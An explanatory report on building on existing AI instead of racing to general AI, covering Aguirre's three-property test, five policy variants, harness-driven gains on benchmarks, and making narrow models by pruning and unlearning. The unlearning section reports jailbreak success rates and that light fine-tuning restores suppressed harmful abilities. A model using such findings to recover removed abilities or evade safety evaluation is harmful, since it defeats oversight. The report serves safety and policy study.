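# Building on Existing AI Instead of Racing to General AI

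## What it means to build on existing AI instead of racing

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system at least as capable as skilled people across nearly all cognitive work and able to act on its own. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, three of the leading developers, aim to build it. Public debate about their work tends to offer two responses: halt AI development, or reach AGI before somebody worse does. Racing means basing decisions mainly on the aim of getting there first. Some researchers and policy writers propose a course in between, which this report calls the intermediate strategy. They would extend, specialise, combine and deploy existing techniques, and hold back from systems that are both fully general and autonomous.

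The case for building on existing AI rests on two claims. The first is that nobody yet knows how to build AGI safely, and the second is that people can have most of what they want from AI without AGI. Each claim needs its own argument, because someone could accept the first and still think people would give up an enormous amount by not building AGI, or accept the second and think AGI harmless.

### Narrow, general, autonomous and tool AI

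Developers train a narrow AI for one task or a small family of tasks. For example, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. It does this extremely well, but it would need new training to do a different kind of task.

A general-purpose AI, such as ChatGPT, handles many tasks, including some that nobody trained it for. It is not necessarily AGI, since a broad system can still be mediocre or quite passive. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) distinguishes narrow from general AI by whether people can predict the kinds of things a system will do. A narrow chess program may find a move that no grandmaster foresaw, but its makers know that it will only play chess. A general system's range of behaviour is hard to predict. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-4 to generate text accurately, and the model developed abilities that its trainers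 neither predicted nor intended.

Autonomy is a separate matter. An autonomous system acts with little outside input, as Waymo's driverless taxis do. An agent is a system that pursues a goal through many steps and chooses its own actions. Tasks with many steps are hard because errors multiply. Aguirre points out that in a task of twenty steps, each step must be about 97% reliable for the whole task to succeed half the time.

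Tool AI is AI that stays under human direction because it lacks at least one of high autonomy, high generality and high capability. Google Maps, for example, works out a route and shows it to the driver, who still does the driving. "Tool" describes how a system relates to its user more than what kind of technology it is, so a tool doesn't have to be narrow. AlphaFold is both a tool and narrow, but Aguirre also counts fairly general assistants as tools, provided that people keep meaningful control over them. He asks for a guarantee for whatever such a system does by itself, meaning a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe it.

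### The three-property test

Aguirre, a physicist who directs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, reinterprets the letters AGI as autonomy, generality and intelligence, where intelligence means competence at cognitive tasks. He argues that only humans currently combine all three at a high level, and that this combination would let a machine replace a person outright. The reasoning seems sound as far as it goes. If a system lacks autonomy, a human still decides what happens. If it lacks generality, it has few means of acting outside its domain, and if it lacks much competence, people can outdo and correct it.

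Under this test, risk rises with the number of properties a system has. Systems with one are the least troubling, and Aguirre's examples are an auction-bidding bot, a small language model and AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. Systems with two are more useful and need serious management. He would have governments forbid the development of systems with all three at full strength until someone can show that doing so is safe. His bar for "full" AGI is higher than the definition given above, since the system must perform roughly all human intellectual tasks at or beyond the level of top experts.

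A chess engine such as Stockfish is an easy case. It plays far better than any human and chooses its own moves, but it does nothing outside chess. It has one property, intelligence, and only in a very narrow form.

A self-driving car can act for hours without a driver and is competent at driving, but it can't do unrelated tasks such as preparing taxes. Aguirre would leave it under the regulation that already applies to it. He concedes, though, that the car is less narrow than it looks, because driving safely takes a good deal of general knowledge about the world, which is partly why self-driving took so long to develop.

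A chatbot also has two, generality and, by now, intelligence on many subjects. It answers when asked a question, then stops. Aguirre would give such a system a safe harbour from the strictest legal liability because he considers it largely incapable of independent action.

The test is harder to apply to coding agents. In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, the company says that one engineer asked the model to design a prototype operating system, starting from an empty folder. The model coordinated more than 1,000 subordinate agents around the clock for eight days, and the result boots on a laptop, with drivers, file storage, windows and a login screen. The model also steers a simulated two-armed robot better than most AI systems built for the purpose.

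None of the three properties is clearly missing here. One can object that a human set the goal, and that a demonstration chosen by the vendor in the month of its stock-market listing is weak evidence of reliability. The model also doesn't match experts at everything, so it is not full AGI in Aguirre's sense. But it is far more general than Stockfish and more autonomous than a chatbot. Aguirre describes his categories as points along continuous spectra and never specifies how high "high" is, an omission that mattered less when he wrote in March 2025.

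A further complication is that the chatbot and the coding agent can be the same model. Fable answers questions in a chat window, but it can work for a week when given scaffolding (software around a model that supplies tools, memory and checks). Autonomy therefore depends largely on the set-up, and a rule aimed only at the trained model would miss it. Aguirre anticipated this, warning that it may be hard to build a very capable general system that nobody can easily turn into an autonomous one. He gave a 90% chance that human-level agency would come from combining models with techniques already known.

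The test also works better for some risks than others because it is designed around loss of control. A specialist system that helps someone make a pathogen could easily pass it. Aguirre accepts this, and would regulate an expert virology system more tightly even if it were narrow and passive.

### Five policies under one name

"Build on what we have" can mean at least five different things, and an argument for one often doesn't support another.

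The simplest version is a freeze, in which developers deploy today's models widely and train nothing stronger. Aguirre quotes the economist Michael Webb, formerly of DeepMind, who thought that stopping at GPT-4 and its contemporaries would still leave "enough to power 20 or 30 years of incredible economic growth". However, Webb's freeze applied only to the size of models. He allowed any amount of further iteration and fine-tuning (extra training on chosen material) at the existing scale, so capabilities would keep improving. Freezing capability itself would be a much stricter limit.

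Building specialists is a different idea, because it gives up breadth but sets no ceiling on strength. A narrow system may be far better than any human at its task. It may also need little computation. AlphaFold took about one hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4.

A third group would recover the breadth by joining limited models and ordinary programs into a composite system. In Aguirre's version, no component comes close to AGI. Only the whole is both general and highly capable, and people can follow what passes between the parts. Safety then depends on keeping people in charge of how the parts connect, since a composite that ran itself would again combine autonomy, generality and high capability.

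Another option is to build a single, very capable general system that only answers questions, while humans take any actions. Writers on the subject call this an oracle. This approach permits much stronger general models than a policy of building specialists would, but it works only if nobody adds the scaffolding that would let the system act.

The last approach is to advance the frontier slowly. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked roughly this of his competitors in 2026. Unlike the other four, this approach limits only the pace of development and rules out no type of system, so it is compatible with reaching AGI a few years late. Without a stopping point, it is a slower version of what the intermediate strategy is meant to avoid.

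| Policy | Permits | Forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze at today's models | Wider deployment, fine-tuning, better scaffolding | Training larger or stronger models |
| Build specialists | Superhuman skill in one domain or a few | New systems with broad competence |
| Combine limited systems | Broad work by many parts, with people overseeing the connections | Any single part that comes close to AGI |
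| Build general systems that do not act | Very capable models that answer, predict and advise | Independent pursuit of goals |
| Advance the frontier slowly | Every kind of system, eventually | Moving faster than the agreed pace |

Most proposals combine approaches. Aguirre wants specialists, composites and passive general systems, all under a limit on computation that he set above what any model trained by early 2025 had used. Unlike a freeze, his proposal would therefore allow somewhat stronger models than existed when he wrote.

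None of the five amounts to "use only existing techniques", and that rule would not be enough by itself. In 2025 Aguirre went through the abilities that general models still lacked and estimated how each would reach human level. For reasoning, he gave 95% to scaling up current methods. For planning, he gave 85% to combining them with other known methods. He concluded that AI was on track for broadly superhuman ability without any new idea. If he was right, a developer could use only existing techniques and still build AGI. The strategy therefore has to set limits based on what systems can do and how much they do alone, rather than on how novel their methods are.

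### From Google Maps to closed gates

The idea began as an objection in May 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute, a small research group that worried about the dangers of AGI. LessWrong's *Tool AI*, an entry on the web forum where much of this debate took place, summarises the exchange. Karnofsky agreed that an AGI acting as an agent would be dangerous, but he thought it unnecessary to build one and used Google Maps to illustrate the alternative, a tool. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, replied a month later that a tool of comparable power would be similarly difficult to specify and make safe, and that leading thinkers about AGI were not generally proposing one anyway. Karnofsky's tool was a general system that does not act, listed as an oracle in the table above, and neither man had such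 a system to examine.

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, later proposed a large set of separate AI services in place of a single tool. In 2023, shortly after the release of GPT-4, the German writer Karl von Wendt argued for turning research away from generality and towards powerful narrow AI. He had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause but thought six months was far too short. He also doubted that anyone would ever prove a self-improving AGI safe, so, unlike Karnofsky, he treated narrow AI as the end goal, perhaps permanently. Readers immediately objected that he had not explained how to stop every company, state and determined individual from building AGI for a century or more. He agreed that he should have addressed this, but answered that even a temporary restraint would provide more time. The objection applies to every version of the strategy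 that stops short of AGI.

In October 2024, Max Tegmark, another physicist and a co-founder with Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, applied the argument to geopolitics. His essay *The Hopium Wars* attacked the plan for a coalition of democracies to win the race to AGI and recommended pursuing controllable tools instead. Five months later, Aguirre proposed a test for which systems cross the line and a means of enforcement, through control of the specialised chips that large models need. Earlier proposals had mostly left both vague.

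### What counts as existing AI in late 2026

In November 2026 the strongest publicly available models include Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which are tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score across many benchmarks (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026). Unreleased models can do more. On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, who had worked with an internal version of Claude, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Two organisations that maintain proof-checking software certified it within a day (Mint, *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times, 2026) adds that Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, and that no human yet fully understands the result.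 Models did less well at office work. Hong tried six of them on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had models design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google that models manage much shorter tasks in real research than benchmark charts imply, though he has little comparable data from Anthropic. Models seem very strong when a machine can check the answer, and much weaker when the task requires judgement.

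Today's AI is uneven, but it is far more capable than the systems earlier writers had in mind. For Karnofsky, existing AI meant route-finding, and the general system was a thought experiment. In 2023, existing AI meant a chatbot. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, recalls that late that year Claude could neither look at a photograph nor search the internet. METR measures models by how long the hardest programming tasks they can manage take a human. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports METR's figures as 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The later figure is very noisy, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, but even the bottom of that range is 75 times the GPT-4 figure.

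This changes what the five policies would do. A freeze in 2023 would have left the world with systems that mostly held conversations. A freeze now would keep agents that work unattended for days. It would also keep Mythos 5.2, a version of Fable's underlying model that Anthropic offers for cybersecurity and biomedical work only to organisations that apply for access, and models that already speed up AI research. METR estimated that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and credited most of the acceleration to AI. Rodriguez notes that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that attribution. The oracle policy has changed even more, from a proposal in 2012 not to build agents to one that would now take them away from people who use them at work.

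## Getting more out of models that already exist

People can get much more out of a trained language model without changing its weights, the numbers its developer adjusts during training. They can do this by changing the text they give the model and how they process its output. Most of these changes cost very little compared with training, and anyone with access to the model can make many of them.

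### What can change while the weights stay fixed

Suppose a bank wants a model to handle customer complaints. It would probably start with the prompt, the text that the model receives. Staff can add a few solved cases, or ask the model to reason step by step before it answers. Step-by-step reasoning helps because a model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of its input, so it can use intermediate results to reach its answer. On recent models, a better prompt may improve scores by only a few percentage points. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) reports gains of up to 4.43 percentage points on competition mathematics for Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, at almost no extra cost.

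The model won't know the bank's rules, so the bank might add retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents and pastes the relevant passages into the prompt. Retrieval can go wrong. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models on 156 banking cases with five harnesses (another word for scaffolding). One model, qwen3.8-flash-next, got 93.6% of the cases right when the harness included a reviewer step, but 82.1% when it could reach the policy only by searching for it.

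A harness can also supply tools, such as a calculator or a customer database. The model writes a request in an agreed format, and the harness runs the program and adds the result to the model's input. Removing tools can sometimes improve results. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) lists a case from the software company Vercel, where cutting the tools from 15 to 2 raised an agent's success rate from 80% to 100%.

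The harness also handles memory, because the model keeps nothing from one request to the next. Anything the model seems to remember is material the harness has sent again. A model can take in only a limited amount at once (its context window), so on a long task the harness has to drop old material, summarise it, or have the model keep notes.

Finally, the bank can pay for more work on each complaint. Reasoning models write out long private working before they answer, and users can often choose how much. The harness can also collect many separate answers and pick one, either by taking the most common or by running a check. AlphaCode, an early programming system from DeepMind, generated thousands of candidate programs for each problem and discarded those that failed the example tests in the problem statement. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson,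 Denain and colleagues, 2023) reports that a small version of AlphaCode with a million attempts at each problem beat a version that took about 100 times as much computation to train but had only 1,000 attempts.

### Changing the weights a little

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, but Davidson and colleagues estimate that it typically takes less than 1% of the computation used in the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. In one of their examples, a model wrote programming puzzles and proposed solutions, a Python interpreter ran the solutions, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on those that worked. This took about 0.04% of the original computation. It improved the smallest model's performance more than switching to a model trained with 22 times as much computation would have.

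Fine-tuning may only make a model do reliably what it could already do occasionally. One way to check is to give both the original and the tuned model many attempts at each problem and see whether the tuned model's advantage disappears. *Beyond Compression* (2026) tested several mathematical models this way. On the easier competition problems, the advantage mostly disappeared, so training had reduced the number of attempts needed to find right answers without adding many new ones. On harder problems, the later training let the models solve more problems even when both versions had many attempts. The training behind released models can be much heavier than a light fine-tune, though, so this doesn't show that a light fine-tune would do the same.

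Fine-tuning can also make run-time reasoning more productive. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) selected training examples by how a model's answers to them changed with extra computation. The resulting model was more accurate at every run-time budget than models tuned on random examples or on problems the model could already solve.

### Compute-equivalent gain

It's hard to compare ten points on a maths test with ten points on a reading test. Davidson and colleagues therefore convert each improvement into the extra training computation, or compute, that would have bought the same score. Take a model trained with compute C, add the technique and record the new score. Then estimate C′, the compute needed to reach that score without the technique. The compute-equivalent gain is

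C′ / C

A gain of 5 means that the technique did as much for that score as training with five times the compute.

For example, a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion weights beat the version with 175 billion on a set of maths problems with the help of a verifier, a second model that rated 100 candidate solutions and submitted the best. The larger model, which had no verifier, had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so adding the verifier helped more than a 26-fold increase in training compute. However, it also multiplied the compute needed to answer a question by about 200.

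In August 2025 Epoch AI made a similar estimate for reasoning models. It fitted a curve to the scores and training compute of OpenAI's ordinary models. Based on that curve, GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much training compute to match o1, the first model that OpenAI trained to reason at length, on a test of PhD-level science questions. Estimates for other models and tests ranged from 1 to 100 times and centred on roughly 10. About half of the gain seemed to come from the extra training and half from the longer thinking, but that split depends on a guess that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was simply Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training.

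The last row of the table gives Epoch AI's estimate, and the others are from Davidson and colleagues.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Running cost, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one language benchmark, lower on others | None | 5 to 50 |
| Step-by-step reasoning on request | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 |
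| A web browser | Over 13 on one question-answering benchmark | 0.01% | 1 |
| A verifier choosing among 100 answers | Over 26 on one maths benchmark | 0.05% | 200 |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own checked puzzles | Over 22 on one coding benchmark | 0.04% | 1 |
| Reasoning training and longer thinking | About 10, with a range of 1 to 100 | Probably under 20% | 10 to 20, in tokens |

It is easy to read too much into these numbers. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and the researchers they relied on may have picked benchmarks that made their techniques look good. A gain can also be large because more training compute barely helps on that benchmark. One of their fitted curves put the gain from fine-tuning plus majority voting at 1.2 million, and they warn that some such estimates look implausibly high. The gains are also often narrow. A calculator helps with arithmetic,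 whereas more training compute tends to help with nearly everything, so a model with a gain of 26 in maths isn't equivalent to one trained with 26 times the compute. The gains in different rows can't be multiplied together either, because some techniques fix the same mistakes.

The measure also doesn't work for agents. If a bare model can't browse the web, no amount of extra training compute would let it match the same model with a browser. More recent studies of harnesses mostly report gains in percentage points instead.

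### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal by acting. Scores depend on efficiency as well as success. A model that needs ten times as many actions as the human baseline earns 1% for that level, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that built the benchmark, reports that people could solve every game in March 2026, while the best AI systems scored below 1%.

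In September the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, but at different reasoning effort settings. With both at maximum effort, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%, and the Provider Adapter run cost about a third less ($17,332 against $26,098).

The harnesses differ in what they preserve between moves. With the standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning and uses compaction, which means summarising a long history to make it fit. OpenAI explained in July why this matters, after its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on the benchmark. According to *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness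 discarded Sol's reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also cut off the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, using about a sixth as many output tokens.

Both runs used the same Astra weights, games and scoring, and the Provider Adapter gave Astra no hints about the games. OpenAI trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, so the adapter is probably better understood as removing a handicap than as adding an ability. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, made a similar distinction in July. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he rejected harnesses built for the benchmark but accepted general settings available to every customer.

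ARC Prize's results at different effort settings fit this reading. With the standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with no reasoning and only 17.5% with low reasoning effort. Perhaps a model that reasons privately writes less in its notes and then loses the reasoning, though ARC Prize did not test this. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting.

### Why other tasks may show a much smaller gap

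Games like these are close to the worst case for a harness with poor memory, because each move teaches the player something it needs later. ARC Prize notes that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike most of the real world, and it does not claim that Astra is AGI. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) adds that a player can work out many of the rules from nearby changes on the screen. Better memory might help less where the important causes are hidden.

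The clearest counter-example is METR (2026), which compared its own fairly simple scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI have tuned for their own models. When METR repeatedly resampled its task-length results, Claude Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code than with METR's scaffold in 50.7% of the samples, which is about chance. GPT-5 did better with Codex in only 14.5%. METR's scaffolds probably had no comparable handicap for the commercial products to remove.

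Other comparisons fall in between. *The Harness Is the Model* found a spread of only 4.8 points among the five banking harnesses when it pooled all the models. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found a swing of 26.7 points for GPT-4o on customer-service tasks, but with only 15 tasks, that amounts to four of them. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a larger comparison on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, in which switching scaffolds changed a single model's score by up to 28 points.

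Whether the model or the harness matters more depends largely on which models are being compared. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) estimated the effect of each across many benchmarks and found that the range between models was 5.2 times the range between harnesses. Among models of similar strength, the harness can matter more. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* reports that six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other on a difficult programming benchmark when all used the same harness, while changing the harness moved Claude Opus 4.5's score by 9.5 points.

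Better models also seem to need less help from scaffolding. In the programming results that *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collected, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 stayed between 73.2% and 77.6%. *Beyond the Model* (2026) found the same general pattern, though very weak models may be unable to use a complicated harness at all. If this continues, scaffolding would help middling models most and the strongest models less and less. But Astra is a very strong model and gained 36 points, so the pattern isn't reliable when a harness lacks something basic.

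### Checkers, costs and stubborn mistakes

Generating a thousand answers is only useful if something can identify the good one. In programming, a machine can run the code. Davidson and colleagues looked at a small model fine-tuned on a larger model's solutions. Its score rose from 7.5% to 38.2% if a Python interpreter had first removed the wrong solutions, and to 21.5% if the solutions were unchecked. Checking also matters in *Schema* (2026), which describes a harness for ARC-AGI-3 in which the model writes a program that predicts how the game will behave. The harness tests each revision of the program against everything that has happened so far. Without that test, one revision improved predictions for the current level but reduced the program's agreement with past events from 97.7% to 65.2%.

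Much valuable work, such as writing an essay or a business strategy, has no such test. Epoch AI found essentially no benefit from reasoning on about a tenth of the benchmarks it examined, and very little on one for creative writing. It suspects that tasks that are hard to check are also hard to train for, but notes exceptions. Its benchmarks over-represent tasks with clear answers, so the share of real work that gains nothing could be higher.

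Extra attempts also cost money. On the earlier ARC-AGI-2 benchmark in late 2025, ARC Prize recorded 37.6% at $2.20 a task for the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5. A system that repeatedly generated and refined answers using Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 54%, at about $30 a task. That price may be low for a mathematical proof but far too high for a customer complaint. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the benefit of longer thinking typically levels off. Astra's Provider Adapter run was cheaper because it avoided repeated work, a saving possible only when the original harness was wasteful.

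Models still make some mistakes even with elaborate scaffolding. METR saw Opus 4.5, running in Claude Code, make a four-step plan, discover at the last step that its solution was poor, and submit it anyway. In another task, it had a limited number of queries and used most of them in a script that never printed the results. Scaffolding can prompt a model to reconsider its plan, but the model still has to recognise that the plan is bad.

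A harness built by hand for one task may not help a model with another. The Decoder reports that in tests with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 used a hand-built harness and scored 97.1% on a familiar ARC-AGI-3 game but 0% on an unfamiliar one. People had supplied much of the understanding needed for the first game, and it did not help with the second.

### What a halt to larger training runs would leave open

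A ban on training larger models would stop none of these techniques, so capability could keep rising, as it could under Webb's freeze on model size. Davidson and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that a government monitoring large collections of AI chips might detect a frontier training run but would miss a fine-tune that costs less than a ten-thousandth as much.

This helps the economic case, because firms could keep improving their tools and harnesses after a halt, and the value of AI could keep rising. How far they could get is uncertain. With the standard harness, moving from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra raised the score from 7.8% to 62.7%, a bigger jump than Astra's gain from the better harness, which suggests that new models still contribute a great deal. But TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Nvidia built a harness that took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to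 clearing every level. On that benchmark at least, a halt before Astra would have made little difference to the final result. Whether the same is true of ordinary work is much less clear, given METR's findings.

The safety case is weaker for the same reason. Anyone who judged the current models safe enough to keep would be judging them with the harnesses available at the time. An evaluator who tested Astra only with the standard harness would have badly underestimated what a customer could get from it by using documented settings. Davidson and colleagues recommend testing models for dangerous abilities with the best enhancements available and treating the results as a lower bound. They also propose a safety buffer, so that restrictions begin before a model becomes dangerous. In 2023, for instance, Anthropic counted a task as passed if its model succeeded 10% of the time.

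Nobody knows how large the buffer should be. Davidson and colleagues do not settle whether there is a limit to how much enhancements can improve a fixed model. They suggest that developers monitor how customers use their models and block risky enhancements. This could work for a model that people access through the developer's servers, but not for one whose weights anyone can download. A halt meant to keep danger at its current level would therefore also have to restrict fine-tuning, tools and run-time computation, which would remove many of the gains that make a halt tolerable.

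## Making specialised systems, and how far they depend on general ones

A policy of building specialised systems works only if developers can make a system very good at one thing without first making one that is fairly good at everything. Developers of language models seldom do this. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, point out that the best models at maths and programming also know about Roman history and home cooking, and that most specialised models are fine-tuned general models. Tegmark had recommended controllable tools in *The Hopium Wars*, so the paper partly tests an assumption behind his proposal.

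A developer can build a narrow system without a general model by starting with random weights and training only on material from the domain. Another way is to take an existing general model and remove what the domain doesn't need. This second method depends on someone having already built the general model, and the narrow system may keep more of that model than anyone intended.

### The parity experiment

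Michaud and colleagues tested training from scratch on an artificial puzzle called compositional multitask sparse parity. The network receives a string of ones and zeros, and the digits at the front act as switches. Each switch stands for a fixed set of positions in the rest of the string, which the network has to learn from examples. When one switch is on, the right answer is 1 if its positions hold an odd number of ones and 0 if they hold an even number. When several switches are on, the same rule applies to the total number of ones across all their positions.

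Suppose that switch A covers positions 1 and 4, switch B covers positions 2 and 6, and the string is 101101.

- With only A on, the relevant digits are 1 and 1. That makes two ones, so the answer is 0.
- With only B on, the relevant digits are 0 and 1. That makes one, so the answer is 1.
- With both on, the relevant digits are 1, 1, 0 and 1. That makes three, so the answer is 1.

A network that can already answer A and B can answer the combined case without finding all four positions at once. The results for A and B are 0 and 1, which contain a single 1 between them, so the combined answer must be 1.

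In the main experiment there were four switches, each covering 4 of 64 positions, so the combined skill depended on 16 positions. Parity is hard to learn because even a learner that has found 15 of the 16 positions is right only half the time. There are about 635,000 ways to choose 4 positions from 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. Networks don't search through the possibilities one by one, but these counts roughly indicate how much harder the combined skill is to learn directly.

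Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on an equal mixture of the four simple skills and the combined one. Within 2 billion examples, 27 of them had learned the combined skill, and most of those needed fewer than 200 million. They trained another 40 networks on the combined skill alone, and none learned it within 2 billion examples.

The likely explanation is that the networks used one of their two layers of artificial neurons between input and output to work out the four simple answers, and the other to combine them. Networks with only one such layer did worse, which fits this explanation. Only 19 of 40 learned the combined skill, and they took much longer. But even the one-layer networks did better than networks trained on the combined skill alone, so the simple skills must also help in some other way.

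Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived" and don't know whether real tasks show effects nearly as strong. Their "broad" training also added only the ingredients of the target skill. Taken strictly, the result supports teaching a medical model anatomy before diagnosis, but not teaching it unrelated subjects such as Roman history. But it's hard to say what counts as an ingredient of a real skill. To understand a patient's account of her symptoms, a model needs ordinary language and a lot of common sense, and it probably gets both from text that has nothing to do with medicine.

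### Cutting down a general model

Pruning deletes parts of a network. Distillation trains a new, usually smaller network to imitate the outputs of a larger one. Unlearning trains a network to lose chosen abilities without changing its size.

To prune a model for one task, a developer switches off each neuron in turn, measures how much the model's error on the task changes, and switches it back on. The developer then deletes the neurons that mattered least and trains the remaining network a little more to recover lost performance. Pruning is harder when skills share neurons, as they often do. Michaud and colleagues took parity networks that had learned two unrelated combined skills and deleted as many neurons as they could while preserving one of the skills. In many of the networks, a little retraining then brought back part of the other skill. How much came back depended on the network's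 random starting weights.

They had more success when they first trained the network on the wanted skill with a penalty for using many neurons. The quantity to minimise was

L + λ Σ ‖θ_g‖

Here L is the error on the wanted skill, θ_g is the list of weights attached to neuron g, and ‖θ_g‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares. λ sets the strength of the penalty. If a neuron contributes little to the wanted skill, its penalty outweighs its benefit, and training pushes all its weights towards zero together. After this treatment, the unwanted skill could not be recovered at any level of pruning.

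The next test used more natural data, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The general network recognised all ten digits with 98.7% accuracy, and the aim was a small network that recognised only even digits, with at least 97% accuracy. Pruned networks generally reached that accuracy with fewer neurons and less training data than networks made by distillation or trained from scratch. Below 25 neurons, only aggressively pruned networks reached it consistently.

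The last test used language models, with Python as the narrow domain. Michaud and colleagues pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta, and retrained it on Python files. They compared the pruned models with networks trained from scratch, some on Python files alone and others also to imitate the larger Llama-3.1-8B. For a given size and amount of data, the pruned models were substantially better at predicting the next piece of code. One predicted Python as well as the original after about 5,400 steps of retraining, despite losing half its neurons and a fifth of the channels that carry information between layers.

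This is useful to anyone who already has a general model. But the comparison excludes the data Meta used to train the original model, so it doesn't show that general training is unnecessary. Distillation doesn't remove the need for general training either, because the teacher is also a general model.

It is also unclear how narrow the pruned models were. Deleting neurons at random worked about as well, after retraining, as deleting the ones that seemed least relevant to Python. So pruning made the model smaller without isolating a set of Python neurons, and most of the specialisation seems to have come from the retraining. Michaud and colleagues did not test what else their pruned language models could still do. This hardly matters for efficiency, but someone who wants narrow systems for safety needs to know which abilities the models have lost.

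### Keeping one subject and forgetting the rest

Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *Exclusive Unlearning*, did test this. Developers who use unlearning normally list the things a model should forget, and then people find harmful requests that weren't on the list. Sasaki and colleagues list only what the model should keep. They have the model generate a wide variety of text and train it to become maximally uncertain about that text, so that it gives every possible next token the same probability. At the same time they fine-tune it on examples from the domain it should retain. The total loss is

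λ × (forgetting loss) + (1 − λ) × (retention loss)

where λ sets the balance between the two. They tried this on four open models with between 1 and 7 billion weights, keeping either medicine or mathematics. The table gives their results for the largest, OLMo-2-7B, when it kept medicine. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get a harmful answer out of a model that would normally refuse.

| Test | Before | After |
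|---|---|---|
| Medical multiple choice, average of four benchmarks | 50.6% | 47.5% |
| School maths problems | 71.3% | 0.4% |
| General knowledge, where guessing earns 25% | 44.2% | 23.1% |
| Easy science questions | 76.3% | 47.9% |
| Successful jailbreaks, on one of two test sets | 29.2% | 0.3% |

The model lost its maths completely but kept most of its medical ability, and its science score stayed well above chance. Sasaki and colleagues found that many of the general questions the smallest model could still answer concerned health or biology, which it represents in much the same way as medicine. It represents harmful requests very differently, so it lost the ability to answer them. That is useful if somebody asks a medical assistant for help with a burglary. The method would presumably work much less well for a virology model, because the questions it should forget are close to the ones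 it has to answer.

Some of the protection comes from software outside the model's weights. When the model's predictions are close enough to uniform, this software treats the question as forgotten and sends a fixed refusal.

Sasaki and colleagues also trained networks with random weights on the same domain examples. These scored nearly 0% and failed to learn basic language. But the medical set contained instructions and answers meant for models already trained on language, and it would be surprising if a network could learn a language from it. The result shows that a good set of domain questions and answers can't replace general training, though it doesn't rule out training a medical model from scratch on a much larger library of medical text.

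Sasaki and colleagues fine-tuned one of their models after unlearning on 400 examples of ordinary, general instructions, and the success rate of attacks rose to about 40%. They conclude that unlearning had suppressed the harmful abilities without fully erasing them. They recommend the method only where nobody will fine-tune the model afterwards, which rules out models with published weights.

One possible response is to distil the model after unlearning. A new network with random weights would learn to imitate the narrowed model's behaviour without inheriting the weights in which the suppressed abilities survive. However, distillation needed considerably more data than pruning to reach the same performance in the Python experiment, and the process would still begin with a general model.

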